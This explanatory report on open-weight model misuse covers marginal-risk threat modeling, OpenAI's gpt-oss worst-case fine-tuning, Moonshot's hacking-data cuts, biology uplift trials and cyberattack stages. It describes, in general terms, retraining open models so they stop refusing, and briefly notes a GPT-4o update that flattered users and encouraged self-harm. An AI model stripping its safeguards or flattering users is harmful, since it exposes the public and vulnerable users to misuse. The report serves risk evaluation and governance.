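A developer that catches an invoice gang using its hosted model can close the gang's accounts, tighten the fraud filter or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), these steps don't affect copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than three million times a month.

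Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open-weight model. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters around it or retrain it until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of text models to disable their safeguards, and that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. A phisher who lacks the skill to retrain a model can download one of these altered copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a study in which users accidentally weakened safeguards while adapting models for harmless purposes.

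Before releasing a model's weights, a developer has to think about attackers and what they might later add to the model, whereas the developer of a hosted model can start with a rough idea of the attackers and correct it as reports of misuse come in. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to release weights, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

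### Six steps from a threat to marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate the marginal risk of misuse from open models. The 25 authors include Narayanan, Kapoor's co-author on the AI Snake Oil essay, and people from Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which publish or promote open models. They based their six steps on threat modeling in computer security, and worked through two examples:

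| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or governments look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter photos of public figures or people they know |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Free tools already search for flaws, and an attacker needs only one | People have long used Photoshop, and an earlier chat bot made over 100,000 such images of women |
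| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use several layers of protection, run the same search tools and pay outsiders who report flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images and several documented incidents |
| 5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk | Fairly easily, because defenders can use models too and have better access to their own systems | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
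| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep their better access to good tools and will invest in using them | Existing models will remain in use even if future ones have strong safeguards |
| **Marginal risk in early 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

Earlier technology could do part of the job in both cases. Open image models added more risk because some people could adapt them to depict a specific person, and others with no photo-editing skill could then use the adapted models. The defences also differ, since a company that finds a flaw in its software can repair it before anyone exploits it, but the victim of a fake image has no equivalent fix.

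The baseline in the fourth step can be existing technology, such as web search, or a more restricted release of the same model. The two examples differ under the second baseline, because keeping the weights private offers more protection against fake images than against the search for flaws. The developer of a closed image model can block sexual images of real people, whereas the developer of a closed language model can see a user searching a program for flaws but can't easily tell whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

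The low rating for software flaws was reasonable in February 2024, but it depended on a lack of known cases and on defenders staying ahead of attackers. Criminals have since used AI in real attacks, so applying the rating to current models would require repeating the analysis.

### Incomplete studies and the burden of proof

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. For example, one study of targeted phishing described the threat but did not cover existing defences, such as mail filters, or give evidence of marginal risk.

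They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but that it doesn't show by itself that open models have increased the risk. It also doesn't show that they haven't, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake. This objection is especially strong for open weights, because the most convincing evidence for the fourth step would come from attacks after release.

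Demanding proof of safety would have drawbacks too. Kapoor and colleagues list benefits of open models that a ban would sacrifice, including independent research, more competition and letting hospitals run a model without sending patients' data to its developer. They admit that their framework has no way to weigh these benefits against marginal risk, or to account for the downsides of withholding a model. The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse, and it can't make organisations cooperate, for example by getting social media companies to remove fake images produced by someone else's model.

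The marginal-risk framework, like the second draft of NIST's guidance on misuse, has no threshold for deciding whether to release a model's weights. OpenAI had to make that decision about gpt-oss in 2025.

### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before release. Other developers had reported how often their open models refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers considered this insufficient because a determined attacker could alter the model, so they made their own altered versions, which they did not release. These versions no longer refused unsafe requests, and the researchers tried to make each one as capable as possible in either biology or cybersecurity.

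The imagined attacker has technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This last assumption is sensible because an attacker who could build such a model wouldn't need gpt-oss.

OpenAI then had to decide how much capability would be too much. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a capability threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

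The attacker who alters the model is therefore an expert, although the threshold concerns novices. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to prepare some of the data they used, so they treat the results as an upper estimate of the help a novice would get. The estimate may still be fairly realistic, because an expert could alter the model once and put it online for novices to download.

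### Results in biology

The biology tests consisted of questions about laboratory work and the stages of creating a biological threat. Wallace and colleagues and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) give these comparisons with human experts:

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher |
| Practical knowledge that is obscure outside the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert who outscored four fifths of the others | Between the two |
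| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | Lower than both |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower |

The altered model did best at writing about a biological threat and worst at finding out why an experiment had failed. The weakness at troubleshooting could matter a great deal to a novice, who will make mistakes in the laboratory and has nobody to ask. But these are written tests, and most of the questions are harmless substitutes for the real task, so the results can't show how far a novice with the model would get.

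OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with other models, including one closed model, its own o3, which it had judged to be below High. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran further tests and found the two models about equal on average.

The open-weight models used for comparison were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but at least one rival came close on most tests. OpenAI did not alter the rivals in the same way, so the study probably underestimates what an attacker could do with them. This bias would exaggerate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's reassuring conclusion more credible.

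### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity tests were hacking puzzles and five simulated attacks on computer networks. On the professional-level puzzles, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models completed a simulated attack without help.

A real attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is over 99% for p = 5% and k = 100. But a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason, so Wallace and colleagues replaced k with k^α, where α reflects how closely the attempts are related. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would be equivalent to ten independent ones, and the chance of success would fall to about 40%.

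Using this formula, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. A well-funded group searching public code for flaws can fail hundreds of times in private, but an attacker inside a company's network who failed that often would probably set off an alarm.

### From ability to harm

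Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. They said this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that the "net new harm" from the release was limited. This is a bolder claim, because they measured abilities and did not estimate how many people would use the model to cause harm.

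Popularity and ease of use affect that number. The model fits on a single high-end processor, which makes it cheaper to run than a much larger rival with the same scores. CAISI, the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a later open-weight model, had less than 5% as many downloads a month after its release as gpt-oss had at the same stage. Most of those users were presumably honest, but two equally capable models can pose different risks if one reaches twenty times as many people. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used only test scores and that ease of use might matter.

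The conclusion is also better supported for biology than for cybersecurity, where OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. CAISI later tested several open models, without OpenAI's alterations, on two sets of hacking tasks. gpt-oss scored 49.5 on Cybench and 42.2 on CVE-Bench, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 35.5 and 36.0. gpt-oss may well have advanced the hacking ability of open models when it came out, but CAISI's table isn't enough to confirm this because it leaves out the other two open models from OpenAI's biology comparison. gpt-oss was still far behind the closed model GPT-5, which scored 73.5 and 65.6.

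Timing affected the biology comparison. At first OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During the assessment, rival companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. OpenAI's baseline included rivals' models, so these releases lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss without making it any safer.

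### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, adding a new test of laboratory troubleshooting and more relevant training data. These changes improved the study, but according to METR (2025), the reviewers could recommend only work that OpenAI could finish in 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the model.

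METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below it, but o3 had outscored experts on three of four biology tests, so that judgment seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, which involved correcting errors in published procedures. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can check that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but without those thresholds they can't check how close o3 was to High.

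METR also noted that the threat model omitted anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. It gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publishes the result. The start-up intends no harm, but its model could be more dangerous than OpenAI's altered version.

The model card also contains property-based tests. On a test of social bias, for instance, both gpt-oss models did about as well as o4-mini, another OpenAI model. These results apply only to the versions OpenAI released. The start-up might make its copy less fair as well as more dangerous, and it would have to repeat both kinds of test to find out.

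### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI had also filtered biological hazards out of gpt-oss's training data and cut back some other biology material, with no noticeable benefit. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss scored about the same in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and had trained without the same cuts. Casper and colleagues cite other researchers who greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, so the result may depend on how thoroughly the developer filters. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, which requires much the same knowledge as defending a computer.

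*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skills. In October 2026, Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

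| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

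If the cuts were meant to avoid giving attackers a better model than the open ones they already had, they worked on this test. K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model, and would have scored 4.8 points above it without the cuts.

The released model scored 81%, but an attacker with enough hacking material might train much of the lost ability back in. The cuts may also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws may be worse at showing which ones are serious.

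### Would the gpt-oss reasoning support a stronger release today?

OpenAI made two arguments for releasing gpt-oss. Even the altered model was generally no more capable than o3, which was below the High capability threshold, and other open models were already about as good in biology. A company that wanted to release a much stronger model in late 2026 would have trouble making the first argument but very little trouble making the second.

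In 2025, knowing that an open model was weaker at cybersecurity than a leading closed model was reassuring, because OpenAI did not consider even its best models very dangerous in this area. It no longer is, because in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An open model could be considerably weaker than Astra and still be above High.

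Open models have also improved. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes that test AI models report that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Still, no model in OpenAI's 2025 study completed any of the study's simulated attacks unaided, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did much better than Kimi K3 on Moonshot's hacking test.

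Further training may also add more than it did in 2025. Wallace and colleagues found that their altered model failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, and that extra hacking practice did little to fix these. But according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later training. If so, more training of a model whose weights were already public raised its score from 33.3% to 81%, even without the hacking material. Moonshot presumably spent far more than OpenAI's imagined attacker could, so a new assessment would have to consider well-funded companies and governments, which OpenAI left out in 2025.

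The second part of the argument would still work, which is its weakness. A new open model that solved 84% of the tasks on Moonshot's test would add almost nothing to what attackers can already do with DeepSeek's model. Suppose ten companies in turn each released a model that let attackers do 5% more damage than the last. Each could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they would increase the damage by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem and recommended considering absolute risk as well. NIST's draft guidance on misuse covers only marginal risk.

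A company could reply that if criminals can download an equally good model, withholding its own would protect nobody and deprive honest users of a useful tool. This is a good argument for a single company whose model adds nothing to what criminals can do. But every company can make it by pointing to the others, so it doesn't establish when they should stop releasing models. For that, they would need a limit on absolute ability that applied however good rival models were.

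Above that limit, a company would need to use the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps and argue that defenders could cope with the new risk. For hacking, it might first give the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and publish the weights after they had used it to find and fix flaws. This would help less in biology, because people's vulnerability to a virus can't be fixed the way a software flaw can.

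## Biology uplift trials: measuring what a model adds for a novice

No novices took part in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss, so OpenAI could not learn from them how far a novice would get with the model. Researchers can measure this more directly with an uplift trial. They recruit people to stand in for the attackers and give them all the same task and resources, but let only some of them use AI models. If the researchers choose at random who gets the models, the two groups should be similar in other respects, and the difference between their success rates is an estimate of marginal uplift.

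Every uplift trial assumes a threat model, even if nobody writes it down. The volunteers represent the threat actor, the control group's resources are the baseline, and the task covers one or more of the steps that lead to harm. Uplift depends on the actor and the baseline as well as the AI model, so these choices can greatly affect the result.

Early trials found little uplift. In January 2024, the US research organisation RAND reported on small teams that had planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, meaning that chance could easily explain any difference. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students'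 by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant.

### Large gains on written tasks

Models from mid-2025 made a much bigger difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. The researchers were from SecureBio, Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

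Ten of the novices had backgrounds outside science, such as English or philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could use several leading ones, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare the models' answers.

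Zhang and colleagues report that models made the novices 4.16 times as accurate. This figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the success rate with models and p₀ the rate without them. Novices without models got about 5% of answers right. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise that to about 18%, which fits the "over 17%" that the researchers give. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times. The average conceals large differences between tests:

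| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In the test in the last row, everyone received the published paper describing the method they needed, and the models' advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper is the reason, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. If they are right, much of the uplift on this kind of task comes from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has it would gain far less from a model.

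Novices using models also often did worse than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices using models scored 42.2%. A person can evidently make the answers worse, because they may ask the model poor questions or reject good advice.

The evidence has some weaknesses. All the written answers came from ten people, and some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep trying for hours without a model. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, incentives may affect participants' performance dramatically.

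Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. The researchers take this as evidence that the safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions. Someone whose questions revealed a plan to hurt people might well get more refusals.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, reported a similar effect on written work in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those with models had 4.7 times the same odds of writing a feasible protocol as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute rates protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5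 means something essential is missing. It had some protocols tested in a laboratory to check the ratings.

An odds ratio is hard to turn into risk without the underlying success rates, which the institute does not give alongside its result. If 10% of the control group had written a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34% of the group with models did. If the control group's rate had been 50%, the figure would be 82%. CSIS also notes that participants only had to write a protocol, not carry it out.

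### The wet-lab trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do the physical work. The trial ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques and worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

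The participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials. Three formed the core sequence, which models the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the group with models and 76 to the control group. The control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and could read online forums but not post questions. The network blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. The other group had the same resources plus every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The trial therefore measured what the models could add rather than how well their safeguards worked.

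To avoid bias, Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance and had the samples judged by people who did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

Five people in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, compared with four in the group with models (5.2%). The models seemed more useful for parts of the work. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. That result is only suggestive, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and excluding people who quit can make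 the groups less comparable.

People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because somebody who gets ahead early in a task tends to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduces the chance of success, to 2.62.

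### What could the trial have detected?

A finding of no significant effect is reassuring only if the trial would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, so they too had underestimated how hard the work would be.

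With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test at the 5% level. If five of the 76 people in the control group succeed, at least 13 of the 77 people with models (17%) must succeed for the result to be significant on that test. But if the true success rate with models were 17%, the count would fall below 13 about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true rate would have to be roughly 21%, more than three times the rate in the control group.

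Hong and colleagues' own figures are a little more favourable. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (a rise to about 17%).

So the trial would probably have missed a model that doubled a novice's chance of success, which would also double the expected deaths if nothing else changed. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 280 people in each group, nearly four times as many as this trial had.

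The trial still provides evidence against larger effects. The confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, which excludes the 3.5-fold improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on their written tasks. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the participants and tasks differed, but the small sample is probably not the only reason the laboratory trial found a smaller effect.

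### Why laboratory work gives a different answer

The chat logs from the wet-lab trial suggest one explanation. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA, another core task, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with access to the models asked for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

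One hard step can cancel out most of the benefit of help with the others. Suppose a project has two steps, and a model raises the chance of completing the easier one from 55% to 69%, about the difference in the cell-growing task. If the harder step succeeds 10% of the time with or without the model, the chance of completing both rises only from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial of 153 people would almost never detect that increase. On a written test, by contrast, participants would get marks for the easier step even if they failed the harder one.

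Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice, so they may spend a week following a wrong answer that an expert might notice and respond to with a better question. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some of the necessary skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

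The UK AI Security Institute rates the models' usefulness to novices more highly. It reports that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it does not say how often novices succeeded without a model, and the link between use and success might arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work harder. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

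Very small trials can still help explain such results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, with or without AI. The researchers concentrated on observing what participants did and how. This seems sensible when there are too few participants to compare success rates meaningfully, since even a handful of people can reveal where novices get stuck.

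### From volunteers to attackers

Researchers cannot recruit real bioterrorists, so they have to judge how closely their volunteers resemble them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies in biology and other fields. Most of the studies recruited convenience samples through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. The median study had 110 participants. Seven of the 16 studies concerned misuse by attackers.

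Participants in the wet-lab trial received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, but 25 of them dropped out or missed too many sessions. A fanatic would presumably be more persistent. That persistence should raise success rates both with and without a model, so its effect on the difference between the two rates is hard to guess.

The effect of extra time is also uncertain. The trial allowed at most 156 hours of work, whereas an attacker might have years. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. If models mainly save time, a deadline exaggerates their value, because people who only needed another month are counted as failures. But extra time would let people learn to use the models better, which could increase the uplift.

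Testing people alone may make a model look more useful than it would be to a group. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, so people in the control group had nobody to ask. Real attackers might have a friend with a biology degree, and a model adds less for somebody who already has an adviser. But a group needs only one member who is good at using AI, so testing people alone could also understate how much a model would help a group.

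The volunteers were probably weakest at using AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph can be the easiest way to show what went wrong. Some hardly used the models at all. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient novices might have achieved more, and warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone who completed the core sequence had shown several useful skills but was still far from having a weapon.

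The trial also covered only novices. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, argues that studies of expert teams are essential but will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Experts may also gain the most from some tools. CSIS describes work from August 2026 in which researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. A novice could not have done this, but a well-equipped laboratory with bad intentions might learn a lot from it. A trial that finds no uplift for novices therefore gives little reassurance about such a laboratory.

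### Specifying the participants

No group of volunteers can represent every attacker, so researchers should state exactly whom they tested. RAND's *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (2026), which covers AI systems that carry out scientific work in several steps, warns that the meaning of a result depends on design choices that researchers often leave unstated. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the RAND team found even small differences in participants' expertise, resources and working conditions could have large and unexpected effects. Zhang wants developers to write a six-attribute profile of the attacker before they design the test.

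The "novices" in Hong and colleagues' wet-lab trial were mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological subjects, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and four hours of AI training. Zhang and colleagues used the same word for philosophy graduates and programmers. Because the participants differed, the two teams' results would be difficult to combine even if both had set the same task.

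The solutions Paskov and colleagues collected from interviews include bringing participants to a similar level of skill with AI, agreeing on what control groups may use, and keeping a fixed version of the model for the whole study. These would make trials easier to compare. But training everyone to the same level has a drawback, because attackers vary in skill and the most skilled may matter most. Researchers could instead recruit one group of ordinary users and another of people who use AI every day, and report their results separately, though this would require more participants.

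It is also hard to keep the model version constant during a trial when models improve so quickly. According to METR, companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of the wet-lab trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants the new models from their three chosen companies as they came out, which was realistic but made it harder to say which model they had tested. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session. Their results and those of Zhang and colleagues are about models that are now more than a year old.

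Anthropic has since tested newer models with PhD biologists. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, it found that those with AI models wrote considerably better plans than those with only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. This trial again tested written work, and its participants were experts rather than novices, so it cannot show whether a newer model would have changed the outcome of the wet-lab trial.

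The baseline is becoming outdated too. The control groups had no AI, so measuring what a new model adds to existing ones would require another group with access to an older model. METR says adding a model is straightforward once the participants are in place, because most of the costs are fixed. But the difference between two good models is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and none, so the groups would also have to be larger.

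### What a knowledge benchmark can add

Developers more often use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions put to the model alone. Like a score for a trustworthiness property, a benchmark score describes the model without specifying an attacker or a baseline. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in their own specialities. Yet novices in the wet-lab trial who could use o3 from the first day completed the core sequence no more often than those without it, a result that someone who had seen only the benchmark score might not expect.

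A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If a model cannot answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to be much help to a novice who wants to make a virus, provided the testers have tried hard to get good answers out of it. METR says that companies could use benchmarks this way to help rule out risks until recently, when models began to outperform experts on most of them. A high score shows that the model's lack of knowledge no longer protects the public, but it does not show whether a novice can use what the model knows.

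Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but some still do. Recent improvements were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A developer could use results on those tasks to decide when to run another trial.

METR puts the cost of the wet-lab trial at $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of creating the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). But a developer can rerun an existing benchmark on each new model within days, whereas the trial took four people more than a year. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to work out how benchmark scores relate to the help novices get. For example, if a model that scored 60% gave novices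 no measurable help and one that scored 80% tripled their success rate, developers would have reason to worry about the next model that scored 80%.

Between trials, a developer would rely on a relationship that might no longer hold. METR accepts this risk for hosted models when misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten safeguards if the next trial gives a worrying result. It does not extend the proposal to irreversible releases. A company that wants to publish a model's weights would have to run the trial first, or leave a wide margin between the model's scores and the level at which it expects novices to succeed.

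## Cyberattacks: modeling how AI changes an attacker's odds

Researchers study biological uplift with volunteers partly because real biological attacks are rare. Cyberattacks happen every day, and investigators record how the attackers got in and what the damage cost. With enough records, an analyst can turn a threat model into an estimate of yearly losses, then estimate how those losses would change if the attackers used AI.

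### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, did the first part of this work at Google DeepMind. They examined more than 12,000 cases in which real attackers had tried to use AI, and sorted examples by the stages of an attack. The stages come from the Cyberattack Chain, a model by the defence company Lockheed Martin:

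| Stage | What the attacker does | How attackers have tried to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Looking up an organisation's staff |
| Weaponization | Prepares tools | Writing malicious scripts |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to get in | Researching flaws in remote-access software |
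| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Installing an email plug-in without the user noticing |
| Command and control | Directs the captured computers from outside | Writing code to read a computer's activity log remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys data | Finding sensitive documents in large collections |

AI helps attackers most at the bottlenecks, the stages that take the most time, money or skill. If a gang spends 70 of every 100 hours looking for a way in, a tool that halved that work would save 35 hours, while one that wrote all its ransom notes might save one hour.

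Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, and used breach records and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks in each. They then tested a model on tasks from those stages. They aim to estimate how much cheaper AI makes each type of attack. One measure they suggest is how reliably the model completes a task, so greater reliability, a trustworthiness property, counts here as greater danger.

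The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks about avoiding detection, but in only 6.25% of attempts at tasks about exploiting flaws. Most earlier tests had concentrated on exploitation, so evaluators may have been focusing on the wrong stage of an attack. But the 50 challenges were divided among several skills, so each percentage depends on only a handful of tasks.

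The records are also incomplete. Part of the evidence comes from how known hacking groups used Google's Gemini, so it would not include attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

To estimate how much more harm to expect when attacks become cheaper, an analyst also has to estimate the number of attackers and attempts. Existing gangs might attack more often, new gangs might start, or existing gangs might carry out the same number of attacks with less work.

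### From stages to dollars

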